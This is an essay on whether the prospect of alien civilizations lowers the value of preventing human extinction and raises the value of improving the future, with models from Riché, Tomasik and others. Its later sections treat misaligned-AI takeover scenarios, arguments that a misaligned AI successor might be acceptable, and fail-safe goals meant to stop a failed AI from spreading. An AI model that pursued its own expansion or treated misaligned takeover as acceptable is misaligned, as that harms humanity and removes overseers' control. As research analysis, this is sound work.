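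We can try to estimate how likely another species like ours would be to evolve on Earth after humanity died out. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees roughly 5.5 million years ago. If a species like ours takes that long to appear on average, with the same chance every year, the probability that none would appear in the next billion years is about one in 10⁷⁹. But this calculation treats our own success as typical, and any species that can do the calculation must already have succeeded, however unlikely that was. Complex animals have existed for over half a billion years, and only one lineage has developed advanced technology.

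In Tremlett's symposium, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen drew on Russell Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence* to argue that another species capable of civilization is unlikely to evolve on Earth. Some traits, such as eyes, have evolved many times. Mogensen finds it reasonably plausible that a culture that keeps building on its own technology isn't one of them. If so, a pandemic that killed all humans would probably end the prospect of a civilization from Earth.

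A late start would matter less than one might expect. Finnveden calculates that a civilization that starts 10 billion years from now could reach 15% of the volume we can reach. If the decline is steady, a successor that is 10 million years late loses about 0.2% of the volume, and one that is 500 million years late loses about 9%. (It would lose more if alien neighbors used the delay to take territory.)

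If there is a 50% chance that a successor would claim the same space and use it as well as we would, preventing human extinction is worth half as much as it otherwise would be. Its value falls from 100% to 50% in an empty universe, and from 16% to 8% if *q* is 0.84 and aliens are equally good. In the second case, the total reduction is more than a factor of ten. I find Mogensen's doubts more persuasive than the chimpanzee calculation, but even a 10% chance of a successor is worth including because it applies whatever one thinks about aliens.

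### Space that waits

Aliens might take a very long time to reach the space we would have settled, and some of its resources would be gone by then. Riché guesses the delay could range from zero, at the border with our nearest neighbors, to 40 billion years or more. Stars like the Sun burn for only about 10 billion years, though smaller ones last much longer.

The loss depends on where an advanced civilization gets its energy. If it mainly uses hydrogen that never formed stars, little is lost by waiting. If it depends on starlight, Riché estimates a loss on the order of 20% for the slightly smaller stars. After allowing for several possibilities, including a successor on Earth, Riché estimates an average loss of about 6%. With that loss, others would recover 79% instead of 84%, and preventing extinction would keep 29% of its value instead of about a quarter. If the loss were 20% in every case,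 preventing extinction would keep about 40%.

The calculation is rough, and part of it assumes that a civilization could live off dark matter or dark energy, which nobody knows how to do. But the direction of the effect is clear enough, and its size is moderate in any version of the calculation.

A civilization that neglects its own survival because it expects others to fill the gap can't assume that the others aren't reasoning the same way. Riché points out that if our choices are linked to those of many civilizations that aren't exact copies of us, most of our influence may come from what our choices reveal about theirs. Shared neglect would do little harm in a crowded region, because if a fifth of the civilizations died out, the rest would mostly divide their space. In a nearly empty region, a fifth of the used space would go to waste.

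### How much is there to gain?

The formula gives the value of each unit added to *p* or *v*, but we may not be able to add many units. The kind of extinction also matters, because the space is left to aliens only if no intelligent life from Earth remains, including AI. In the symposium, MacAskill called this total extinction, as distinct from human extinction.

MacAskill put the chance that total extinction on Earth becomes unavoidable this century at 1% to 5%. The researcher Fin Moorhouse thought literal extinction was much less than 1% likely, mainly because it is hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that leaves no AI behind. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, gave about 90%, largely because Colbourn doesn't expect an AI that replaces us to count as life or to matter morally.

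Eliminating a 3% risk of total extinction this century would raise the expected value of our future by about 3% if we are alone, but by only about 0.75% if other civilizations would make up for three quarters of the loss. In the second case, making the future 1% better would be worth more than eliminating the risk.

Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, told the symposium that a civilization from Earth would by default achieve only about 0.0001% of its potential value, because our descendants would spend nearly all their energy on things that aren't especially valuable. On that view, raising by one percentage point the chance of achieving 1% of the potential value would be worth a hundred times as much as preventing certain extinction. John admitted that his numbers did not have a very firm basis.

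MacAskill is more hesitant about valuing resources this way. If value is proportional to the number of stars used, a peaceful, happy society that lasts for five billion years but never leaves the solar system achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible, which MacAskill finds hard to believe. If value instead levels off as more stars are used, a fairly ordinary good future may already be close to the best one, and there is much less to gain from improving it.

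MacAskill asked whether we should expect aliens to resemble our present civilization or an improved version of it. Riché answered that the choice hardly matters as long as the two differ by less than 1%, and that the difference would become large only if we knew much more about the effects of our actions, for instance if we were choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. But if all our efforts can improve the future by less than 1%, work on the quality of the future would also achieve little, and most of the case for moving resources toward it disappears.

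### Which aim is easier to achieve?

Mogensen noted that extinction is permanent, while a change in a society's values can fade within a few generations. Improvements last for billions of years only if something locks them in. MacAskill thinks such lock-in is considerably more likely this century than extinction, either because advanced AI enforces a set of institutions or because each star system becomes so easy to defend that its first owners keep it. Mogensen's first instinct was that extinction is at least as likely.

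If aliens would make up for part of what is lost when humanity dies out, an improvement to the future needs a smaller chance of lasting to be worth as much as an increase in our chance of survival. If we are alone and likely to survive, a 1% improvement must be almost certain to last to be worth as much as a one-percentage-point increase in our chance of survival. If others would make up for three quarters of our loss, a one in four chance of lasting is enough. Someone who thinks only one improvement in a hundred will last should still prefer survival in either case.

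Preventing extinction also has more supporters. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, and MacAskill calculates from this that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. Tremlett doubted that a number designed for much smaller trade-offs applies at this scale. Hardly anyone is paying to ensure that distant galaxies are used well. That makes it harder to build support for such work, but MacAskill thinks it also leaves the best opportunities untaken, and recalls that reducing the risk of an AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago.

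In another comment, Riché questioned whether the two aims differ much in difficulty. The best ways to prevent extinction, such as controlling AI systems and stopping people from misusing them, overlap a good deal with the best ways to improve the future, such as AI alignment and governance. Riché remarked that some critics say the two kinds of work are the same, while others say that one is far easier than the other, and they can't both be right. This reply is fair when both aims concern AI, but it is less convincing for pandemics, where stockpiling protective equipment is a far better defined task than giving an AI good values.

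### The people alive now

A strict total consequentialist would give relatively little weight to the deaths of eight billion people in a pandemic, because even a quarter of a vast future outweighs them. But few people are strict total consequentialists, and everyone else still has near-term reasons to prevent pandemics.

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, leans toward a person-affecting view, so he already favored improving the lives of those who will exist anyway. MacAskill pointed out an odd consequence of views like this. Almost anything we do changes which humans are born in the future, so it is hard to benefit particular future humans. But distant aliens will be the same individuals whatever we do today, so we could benefit them by leaving them our share of space.

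### What changes for AI

In Riché's simple model, an aligned AI always expands and produces value, while a misaligned one expands half the time and produces none. (Whether a misaligned AI does extra harm by taking space from aliens is a separate question.) If there is a 50% chance that we align our AI and nobody else would use the space, adding one percentage point to the probability of survival is worth 0.67 times as much as adding one to the probability that whatever expands from Earth is aligned. If others would make up for three quarters of the loss, the ratio falls to 0.17, because survival is worth less while alignment work keeps its full value.

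The model is much more sensitive to the chance of alignment than to aliens. If that chance is 1%, survival is worth 0.02 even in an empty universe, because what survives would almost always be a misaligned AI. Pessimism about alignment lowers the value of survival by a factor of more than 30, while aliens lower it by a factor of four. Riché also tried a version in which probabilities close to zero or one are harder to change. In that version, the value of survival work fell from 56% to 14% of the value of alignment work in the optimistic case, and from 26% to 6% in the pessimistic one.

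Much AI safety work improves the future rather than just helping humanity survive, so it keeps more of its value if others would take the space. As MacAskill noted, alignment research mostly improves the future of intelligent life from Earth, since an AI takeover would usually leave an AI in charge. Work to stop people from using AI to build a deadly virus is closer to pure survival work and loses more of its value. When somebody asked the symposium what people would do differently, one participant found it surprisingly hard to name examples, because caution in building advanced AI serves both aims. The clearest examples were less work on asteroids and supervolcanoes and more on the rights of digital minds.

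The amounts of money involved are modest too. Riché estimates that in 2024 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy spent 4% of its budget on biosecurity and pandemics and 18% on risks from advanced AI, not counting a broader category that covers both. Moving three quarters of the biosecurity and pandemics money to AI risks would have raised spending on AI risks by about a sixth.

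## Is human colonization justified as the lesser evil?

On a strongly suffering-focused view, a settled galaxy may be worse than an empty one, even if most of the people in it are happy. Someone who holds this view and thinks there are no aliens would prefer that space stay empty. But if aliens would otherwise settle it and cause more suffering than we would, human colonization could reduce total suffering by keeping them out.

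Tomasik estimates a 70% chance or so that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. Colonists might spread wild animals to other planets, and most wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. They might simulate evolution, or possible wars with rivals, in so much detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. Some of the algorithms inside a large AI could suffer too, and Tomasik fears that profit and power would matter more than compassion. Aliens could do all of this too, so the lesser-evil argument depends on how much worse they would be and how likely they are to come.

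### Tomasik's model

Tomasik scores outcomes by the suffering they contain, using made-up numbers. Colonization by aliens scores −1, and colonization by humane people from Earth scores −0.5, assuming we are kinder than the average civilization. If humans stay on Earth, aliens come later with probability *P*, so the expected score is −*P*. Humane colonization is therefore better if *P* is above 0.5.

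But the people who leave Earth may not stay humane. Competition could wear their compassion away, or a misaligned AI could take over. Tomasik calls the probability that humane values lose control *Q*, and scores colonization in that case at −1, the same as for aliens. The expected score of colonization from Earth is then

−1 × *Q* − 0.5 × (1 − *Q*).

If *Q* is 0.5, this comes to −0.75, and colonizing is better only if *P* is above 0.75. Each increase of 0.1 in *Q* raises that threshold by 0.05. Tomasik suspects that *Q* is higher than 0.5, because power on Earth has changed hands so many times.

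Aliens can also lose control of their AI, so Tomasik introduces *H*, the score of colonization by a misaligned AI, and assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to build one. If *Q* is 0.5, colonizing is better when *P* is above (*H* − 0.5)/(*H* − 1).

| Score of a misaligned AI (*H*) | Colonizing is better if *P* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (no suffering) | 50% |
| −0.5 (same as humane colonists) | 67% |
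| −1 (same as aliens who keep control) | 75% |
| −2 | 83% |
| −10 | 95% |

The threshold rises because a very harmful AI makes our kindness matter less. If nearly all the expected suffering comes from cases where an AI escapes its makers' control, colonization from Earth is about as bad on average as colonization by aliens. The remaining difference is that our colonization would certainly happen, while theirs might not.

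### Would enough aliens come?

*P* is a probability and the displaced share *q* is a fraction of space, but they are interchangeable if suffering grows in proportion to space. A 50% chance that aliens take everything is then as bad as a certainty that they take half. We can therefore use the estimates of *q* as *P* in Tomasik's model, with *Q* at 0.5 and *H* at −1.

| Source of the estimate | Score if Earth stays home | Score if Earth colonizes | Effect of colonizing |
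|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's model | −0.64 | −0.75 | Worse by 0.11 |
| Tomasik's upper limit | −0.70 | −0.75 | Worse by 0.05 |
| Riché's reading of Cook's model | −0.84 | −0.75 | Better by 0.09 |

The middle row, Tomasik's limit on the chance that aliens would eventually come, errs in favor of colonization because late arrivals could reach less of our space. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik notes that they would also have less time to run computations, but ignores this because it changes the result by a factor of about two at most. That is reasonable when the other quantities are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, but here a factor of two would reduce 0.84 to 0.42 and reverse the answer. Riché estimates less decay in resources, and the argument still holds with the average loss of 6%, but not with a loss of 20%.

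If we count only our direct effects, and not those of our exact copies, *q* is at most 0.5 even in Cook's model. The argument then fails unless humane values are certain to keep control.

Finnveden makes the same comparison without *Q* and says that our colonization could reduce suffering if alien colonization is more than 1.4 times as bad. The general threshold is 1/*q*, so 1.4 corresponds to a *q* of about 0.7, the rounded figure in Finnveden's summary. The threshold would be about 1.6 with the more exact 0.64, and 1.2 with 0.84. In Tomasik's model, alien colonization is twice as bad as colonization by humane colonists, but only 1.33 times as bad as the average colonization from Earth.

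### More colonization or better colonization

Even if *q* is 0.84, making colonization more likely achieves little. The advantage of colonizing is only 0.09, so raising the chance that Earth colonizes by ten percentage points improves the expected score by 0.009. Lowering *Q* by ten points improves it by 0.05 if Earth is certain to colonize, and still does more good than the first option as long as the chance of colonization is above 18%. However, lowering *Q* by that much may be much harder than raising the chance of survival by ten points.

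If *q* is 0.64, extra colonization does harm, but lowering *Q* helps exactly as much as before. Someone unsure which estimate is right therefore has a much better reason to work on values than on colonization.

The answer depends on what happens when humane values lose control. A misaligned AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still need science, and might experiment on sentient creatures or build sentient robots to run its factories. Tomasik thinks such an AI could cause much more suffering than a humane one, but that some versions could cause less. If *H* were −0.4, lowering *Q* would slightly increase suffering. Someone who wants to reduce suffering can avoid relying on *H* by trying to make humane colonization less harmful. If *Q* is 0.5 and Earth is certain to colonize, improving the humane score from −0.5 to −0.4 gains 0.05 whatever a misaligned AI would do.

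### Ana and Chris

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, used the prospect of other colonizers in 2018 to argue for preventing human extinction. They judge the future by our reflected preferences, meaning what we would want after learning and thinking a great deal more. They suppose that these preferences depend partly on human culture and human brains, so our descendants are more likely to share them than aliens are. (Several readers of an early draft disagreed, and expected their own reflected preferences not to depend on being human.)

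In their example, Ana thinks human colonization would do more harm than good and Chris thinks the opposite. Ana should expect alien colonization to be even worse, so human extinction would no longer leave a harmless, empty universe. This should make her less opposed to preventing extinction. For Chris, the effect could go either way, because he might think the aliens' future would be bad or merely less good than ours.

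Suppose Ana expects human colonization to produce 4 units of good and 8 of bad, while Chris expects 8 of good and 4 of bad. Both expect aliens to produce 10 units of good and bad combined, instead of 12, with half our ratio of good to bad. Ana therefore expects 2 units of good and 8 of bad from aliens, and Chris expects 5 of each. A 50% chance that aliens would colonize space in our place raises the value of preventing extinction from −4 to −1 for Ana and leaves it at 4 for Chris. For someone who finds both outlooks equally plausible, the value rises from 0 to 1.5.

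But Ana's own answer is still negative, even though the presence of other colonizers makes extinction less attractive to her. The effect is also smaller if alien values are so foreign that their galaxies would contain little that Ana considers good or bad. If aliens produced 2 units instead of 10, her figure would move only from −4 to −3.4. Brauner and Grosse-Holz include this possibility in their derivation.

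They also mention that humans might be worse at coordination than, say, intelligent ants, and so more likely to build an AI they can't control. They don't put much weight on such specific guesses, but this one can matter a lot in Tomasik's model. Suppose *H* is −2, and humans have a 60% chance of losing control while aliens have a 40% chance. Colonization then scores −1.4 on average whether humans or aliens do it, so human colonization can never be better than leaving space to aliens, however likely they are to come.

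### DiGiovanni's reply

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni critiqued their argument in 2021. He points out that someone who thinks human colonization is bad can favor preventing extinction on these grounds only if they believe other colonizers would be more than 1/*p* times as bad, where *p* is the probability that those colonizers would replace us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that *p* is 30%, so the others would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad. DiGiovanni adds that even this threshold is too low, since latecomers would reach less space.

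DiGiovanni doesn't think the evidence supports such a large factor. We have one example of a species that might colonize space, and its record on kindness is mixed. Aliens with foreign values might also do less harm as well as less good. In DiGiovanni's view, this much uncertainty is a reason to improve future lives rather than to change the probability of extinction in either direction. (Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't say that aliens alone are enough to make survival good for someone like Ana.)

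If *p* is closer to 0.84 than to 0.3, the required factor is only 1.2, but it has to hold for the average colonization from Earth, including cases where humane values don't end up guiding it. Suppose humane colonists would cause 25% less suffering than aliens, and *Q* is 0.5. The average colonization from Earth would then be 12.5% less harmful than alien colonization, so alien colonization would be only 1.14 times as bad. A moderate advantage in kindness isn't enough, even on the high estimate of how many aliens there are.

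### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Our descendants will probably know more about aliens than we do, so we could try to keep humanity alive and let them decide whether to colonize. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option has some value, but not much. To stay home for moral reasons, our descendants would need good values and enough coordination to stop anyone from leaving. People like that would probably colonize fairly humanely anyway. A misaligned AI or an indifferent government wouldn't use the option at all.

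In their illustration, colonization scores −10 for someone focused on suffering if good people control it, and −100 if indifferent people do. Having the option to stay home changes the −10 to 0 but leaves the −100 unchanged. Tomasik is also doubtful, because most people who discovered a huge new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, and some of those minds would suffer terribly.

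### Rescue missions

Besides keeping out worse colonizers, human colonization could help beings who are already suffering on other worlds. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. His website, HedWeb, acknowledges that the idea has "a distinct air of science fiction", but he returned to it in a conference talk, *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions* (Pearce, 2025).

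Vinding (2015), in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, likewise argues that people who want to minimize suffering should not aim for human extinction, because humanity has to engage with the world to reduce suffering. Tomasik disagrees with Vinding's view that intelligence from Earth is more likely to reduce suffering than to increase it.

Tomasik has several doubts about rescue missions. Nobody has found any aliens to rescue, and most alien life may be bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might insist on leaving alien habitats alone, and others might not want to fund the missions unless they could mine the planets. It is also easier to send a small capsule of microbes that seeds a planet with life than a probe that can relieve suffering on a planet where life already exists.

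Even if every planet in reach had suffering animals and our descendants were determined to help them, Tomasik would still expect colonization to increase suffering, because life on a planet uses only a tiny part of its star's energy. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A civilization that used all the light of a star like the Sun for computation would cause more suffering than it relieved on a planet like ours, unless its computations caused less than a billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as nature does. This seems to be Tomasik's strongest objection. It would not apply to rescuers who left the rest of the star's energy alone, but such restraint would be unusual in a civilization that had crossed intergalactic space.

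Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful, and offer a rough calculation based on what they call "wild guesses". They give a 20% chance that, with more knowledge, we would find the universe already full of things we care about, which might not even be animals. They suppose that our descendants would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving what is bad. They also suppose that our descendants would spend 40 times as much on aims we share as on aims directly opposed to ours. In expectation, colonization would use about 5% of these resources to relieve suffering and 2.5% to create it, so it would relieve twice as much as it created.

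DiGiovanni accepts the first two numbers but would put the ratio at 10 to 1 at most. Descendants who love life may think they are helping aliens by increasing the aliens' numbers, which could add to extreme suffering. At 10 to 1, colonization creates 10% and relieves 4.5%. The break-even ratio is about 20 to 1, and nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the real ratio is above or below that.

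The calculation also includes only suffering that comes from aims opposed to ours. Most of Tomasik's worries are about suffering that nobody wants, such as pain in useful algorithms or scientific simulations. Someone who shares those worries should expect the balance to be worse than either ratio implies, though rescue missions still make colonization look somewhat better.

### When colonizers meet

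If humans and aliens both colonize space, they may fight. Michael St Jules warned in a comment on DiGiovanni's critique that a war against aliens who want only to expand could cause more suffering than leaving them the space. The aliens might even torture people on a vast scale to pressure anyone who cared.

Finnveden estimates that colonization by Earth would raise the number of civilizations visiting about 1.7% of the reachable universe from one to two. This newly contested space is a little over a third as large as the space Earth would reach first. If the same proportion held when *q* is 0.84, and conflict in the newly contested space added a quarter as much suffering per galaxy as alien colonization does, that suffering would cancel the whole 0.09 advantage of colonizing.

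Contact might also do good. Tomasik suggests that we could persuade aliens to treat the minds they create more humanely, and civilizations with different aims can often both gain from bargaining. But an advantage of 0.09 is small and could easily disappear if something went wrong.

Tomasik also argues that if our choices are linked to those of aliens, our decision not to colonize makes it slightly more likely that they won't either. He thinks this effect is probably weak. The 0.84 figure requires links with exact copies, but one can accept those without accepting strong links with neighboring civilizations that are quite different from ours.

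### Compromise

Tomasik argues that people who conclude that colonization would add suffering should not try to stop it. Some people will keep developing the technology whatever others think, and they will end up with most of the world's power. They are also likely to be the people who most want to colonize space, so opponents have only a tiny chance of complete victory. He recommends a bargain in which suffering reducers let the others colonize space in return for safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife and not running simulations that contain suffering.

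Suppose opponents of colonization have a 1% chance of preventing it altogether, or a 30% chance of a bargain that would reduce the suffering it causes by a tenth. If nobody else would use the space, trying to prevent colonization reduces expected suffering by 1%, while seeking the bargain reduces it by 3%. The possibility of aliens strengthens the case for the bargain. In Tomasik's model with *P* at 0.64, even a guaranteed end to colonization would improve the score by only 0.11, because aliens would take much of the space, and lowering *Q* by 22 points would improve it by the same amount.

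Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other once but both do better if they keep cooperating. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies never betrayed first but did retaliate, so Tomasik thinks suffering reducers should start by cooperating and reconsider if the other side makes no concessions. Donors could begin now by moving money from campaigns that cancel each other out to a project both sides support.

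He also worries that hostile tactics could turn "suffering reducer" into an insult, even though almost everyone wants to prevent suffering. A bargain would also do well if he is wrong about colonization, which he thinks has about a 30% chance of preventing more suffering than it causes. He resisted this case for cooperation when Carl Shulman first made it, but later decided Shulman was right.

DiGiovanni also rejects any attempt to make extinction more likely, because it would discredit the cause, could bring about other catastrophes, and would conflict with common sense and the respect people owe to others' values. DiGiovanni claims only that someone focused on suffering may reasonably work on something other than preventing extinction.

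The bargain's weak point is enforcement. If supporters of colonization will hold most of the power later, they could accept help now and ignore the safeguards once they have left. Tomasik wants "robust bargaining arrangements" but describes none that could bind people in another galaxy. Suffering reducers would therefore do best to ask for safeguards that take effect before anyone leaves, such as limits on what the AI running the expansion may simulate.

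## Is a misaligned AI worse if it takes space from aliens?

A misaligned AI that kills everyone might fill galaxies that an equally deadly pandemic would leave to aliens. If no aliens would ever reach those galaxies and the AI makes nothing of value, the two disasters are equally bad in the long run. If alien civilizations are common, the AI also prevents whatever they would have made there.

Suppose our descendants would settle 100 galaxies and produce 10 units of value in each, or 1,000 in total. If Earth produced no expanding civilization, aliens would settle 84 of those galaxies and produce 9 units in each, or 756 in total. Extinction would then lose 244 units, while a takeover by an AI that expanded but produced nothing of value would lose all 1,000, because the AI would occupy the galaxies aliens would have settled. If civilizations were so rare that no aliens would reach these galaxies,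 either outcome would lose 1,000 units.

Aliens make extinction less bad, which leaves an AI takeover as the worse of the two, but they don't make the takeover any worse compared with a good future. They also give us a reason to prevent an AI we fail to align from expanding into space. Doing so saves 756 units in this example, but nothing in a rare-Earth world.

### From a forum post to a model

The early Effective Altruism Forum post on alien colonization used this argument to rank existential risks. It recommended putting more effort into preventing disasters that would keep aliens out, such as a rogue AI, than into preventing biotechnology or nanotechnology disasters. In the comments, its author imagined one advanced civilization for every 100 galaxies, with each civilization able to reach its neighbors' galaxies as well as its own. If nanotechnology destroyed one civilization, a neighbor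 could do something worthwhile with the 100 empty galaxies.

Another commenter applied Finnveden's rounded estimate that others would take 70% of our space. If aliens would use space as well as we would and the AI's use of it would be worthless, preventing such an AI is about three times as good as preventing extinction. This assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it, but a third commenter noted that aliens might be stronger than the AI or might trade with it.

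Riché asked LessWrong users what would follow if aliens were common and used space well. One reply proposed fail-safes that would stop an AI from spreading if alignment failed. Riché estimated the value of this proposal in a 2025 model. The proposal is a form of what Riché calls "Plan B" AI safety, meaning work to improve the future in case we fail to align AI.

### The three-outcome model

Riché gives an expanding civilization with an aligned AI a value of 1 and one under a misaligned AI a value of 0. If nothing expands from Earth, aliens supply a value of *C*. Let *S* be the probability that Earth produces an expanding civilization, and *A*|*S* the probability that it is aligned if it does. The expected value of the future is then

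*U* = *S* × (*A*|*S*) + (1 − *S*) × *C*.

In the optimistic scenario, we have a 50% chance of aligning our AI. An aligned AI always expands and a misaligned one expands half the time, so *S* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. *A*|*S* is then 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. Riché multiplies this by 0.75, the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis estimate of how much of our value others would replace, which gives a *C* of 0.5.

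We can now compare the value of moving a unit of probability from one outcome to another. Preventing extinction gains 0.67 but loses the aliens' 0.5, for a net gain of 0.17. Preventing a misaligned AI from expanding raises the value from 0 to 0.5, and aligning an AI that would have expanded anyway raises it from 0 to 1.

In the pessimistic scenario, the chance of alignment is only 1%.

| | 50% chance of alignment | 1% chance of alignment |
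|---|---|---|
| Chance that Earth expands (*S*) | 0.75 | 0.505 |
| Chance of alignment if it does (*A*\|*S*) | 0.67 | 0.020 |
| Value aliens would supply (*C*) | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Gain from preventing extinction | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Gain from keeping a misaligned AI at home | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Gain from aligning an AI that expands | 1 | 1 |

In both columns, keeping a misaligned AI at home is worth three times as much as preventing extinction. The 0.75 means that aliens would replace, on average, three quarters of the value Earth would produce, so our survival adds only the remaining quarter. If aliens would replace half of that value, the two aims would be equally good, and if they would replace a quarter, preventing extinction would be three times as good.

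Plan B's near-zero value relative to alignment in the pessimistic column is too low, because a percentage point of alignment is much harder to gain when the chance of alignment is near zero. In Riché's version of the model that allows for this, Plan B (keeping misaligned AIs at home) is worth 56% as much as alignment work in the optimistic scenario and 19% in the pessimistic one. If we instead multiply the odds of each success by the same small factor, Plan B is worth about 38% as much as alignment in both scenarios, so pessimists have as much reason as optimists to spend some of their effort on it.

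Even if every misaligned AI stayed at home, the expected value of the future in the optimistic scenario would rise only from 0.625 to 0.75. Perfect alignment would raise it to 1.

### If aliens are better at alignment

The model ties the aliens' chance of solving alignment to ours, so when ours falls from 50% to 1%, *C* falls from 0.5 to 0.015. This is reasonable if alignment is so hard that almost any species would fail, but much less reasonable if the pessimism is about how humans in particular are approaching it.

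Soares is pessimistic about humanity but guesses that only a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If aliens would take 84% of our space, succeed two-thirds of the time and, when they succeed, produce as much value as we would, *C* is 0.56. With a 1% chance of alignment on Earth, keeping a misaligned AI at home is worth 0.56 instead of 0.015. Preventing extinction becomes harmful in the long run, with a value of about −0.54, because whatever expanded from Earth would almost always be worthless and take the place of something good.

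Riché recognizes that Plan B matters more for people who think humanity is unusually bad at this. But the result about extinction depends on combining Soares's guess about alien success with a much higher value for alien futures than Soares gives them. If a successful alien future is worth only a hundredth of a successful human one, *C* falls to about 0.006. Preventing extinction is then good again, and worth more than twice as much as keeping a misaligned AI from spreading into space. Because a single guess about alien values can reverse the conclusion, it would be reckless to treat human extinction as acceptable on this basis, even for someone who ignored the interests of everyone alive today.

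### What is a misaligned AI's future worth?

Riché describes assigning zero value to a misaligned AI's future as a middle-ground assumption. Some people think such a future could be quite good.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that an AI could fail to do what we want and still be a good successor. He counts an AI as a good successor if we would rather hand it the universe than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. For example, we might simulate evolution until it produced a civilization somewhat like ours, then give that civilization control. It wouldn't be trying to serve us, but its future might be worth about as much as ours. Christiano finds the golden rule compelling in this case, and thinks a good citizen of the cosmos might prefer to give way to such a civilization rather than take a large risk of destroying everything.

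Christiano doesn't think we can count on getting an AI like that. People who expect to be happy with whatever AI does tend to compare it to our children, but we could just as well compare it to a corporation. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through the universe pursuing some strange goal that grew out of profit. Christiano guessed that the good-successor route would recover 25% of the value we lose by failing at alignment, but said that more thought could change this estimate to zero or to more than 90%.

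The AI researcher Matthew Barnett went further in 2024, arguing that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer aligned AI. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it may be common in sophisticated minds. AIs that learn from human data will probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable. But few humans are utilitarians. Most want to preserve wild habitats despite the suffering in them, and Barnett expects an aligned AI to spend most of its resources on human consumption.

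To see how these views affect Plan B, let *m* be the value of a misaligned AI's future, on the scale where an aligned one is worth 1. To treat both sides alike, suppose that alien failures are also worth *m* and that aliens still supply three quarters of what an expanding civilization from Earth would produce on average. The gain from keeping a misaligned AI at home is then

0.75 × [*A*|*S* + (1 − *A*|*S*) × *m*] − *m*.

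| Value of a misaligned AI's future (*m*) | Gain at 50% alignment | Gain at 1% alignment |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as an aligned one is good) | 1.25 | 0.28 |
| 0 (Riché's assumption) | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 (Christiano's guess) | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| 1 (as good as an aligned one) | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Under Christiano's guess, the gain shrinks by more than a third in the optimistic scenario and becomes negative in the pessimistic one. In the pessimistic scenario, nearly every civilization loses control of its AI, so the aliens who would take our space are mostly misaligned AIs too, and they would create less total value with it than ours would. Plan B then does harm if *m* is above about 0.06, compared with two-thirds in the optimistic scenario. Plan B therefore makes most sense for people who think that civilizations often succeed at alignment and that misaligned AIs create little value.

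One participant in a LessWrong exchange thought a misaligned AI would probably be somewhat worse than no civilization from Earth, because it would take space from aliens, but considerably better than space going unused forever. The participant guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI control would produce about a sixth as much value as human control. That is low enough for Plan B to help in the optimistic scenario, but not in the pessimistic one.

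Barnett gives good reasons to doubt that a misaligned AI would be an unconscious machine in a dead universe. But a conscious AI could still use its galaxies badly. Christiano separates whether an AI deserves our concern from whether we should be happy with what it does, and Barnett's case is much stronger on the first question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to the charge of favoring humans in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They too hope to love the strange minds that humanity might one day build or meet, and they oppose rushing to superintelligence because they expect rushing to ruin that hope.

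Even people who are unsure whether AI futures are good have a reason to prefer alignment. As Christiano points out, an aligned AI lets us keep thinking and hand over control later if that seems right. Barnett objects that this arbitrarily favors the human species' values. For a total utilitarian, the option to decide later is valuable only to the extent that the people in charge are likely to use it well, but we lose that option if a misaligned AI takes over.

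### Suffering

The first row of the table matters because a misaligned AI could create enormous suffering without intending to. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that an AI indifferent to suffering would create minds that suffer if doing so helped its goals even slightly. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) examines how a superintelligent AI could cause suffering on this scale. Pain evolved because it guides behavior, and it may be the simplest way to do so. If it is, an AI would have a reason to build pain into worker robots. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, it would be less common.

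Gloor (2016) suggests in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that an AI might simulate evolution many times to estimate how common aliens are and what they value. Doing so could add to the simulated suffering that worries Tomasik.

Someone who counts only suffering would again ask whether the AI or the aliens would cause less of it. If aliens would take 84% of the space, keeping the AI at home reduces suffering only if the AI would cause more than 84% as much suffering per galaxy as the aliens would. An AI that tiled its galaxies with lifeless objects might cause less suffering than a civilization with farms and wildlife. Riché's score of zero hides this disagreement, because it applies both to a future with no minds and to one with equal amounts of joy and agony.

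### Making failure modest

The proposed remedy is to give an AI goals that would keep it from spreading if alignment fails. Gloor calls measures like this "graceful fails" and describes two.

- A backup goal takes over if the AI's main goal fails certain safety tests. It would be simpler and less ambitious, and therefore less likely to lead to something terrible. The difficulty is choosing tests that people with different values can accept, and making sure the backup takes over when it should.
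- A dummy goal is for researchers who are testing early systems and don't expect a sudden jump in ability. It should be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress, but lead to a tolerable result if the system unexpectedly becomes superintelligent.

Gloor proposed these measures to reduce suffering, not to leave room for aliens. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* builds on that proposal and likewise looks for measures that would limit the damage if alignment failed.

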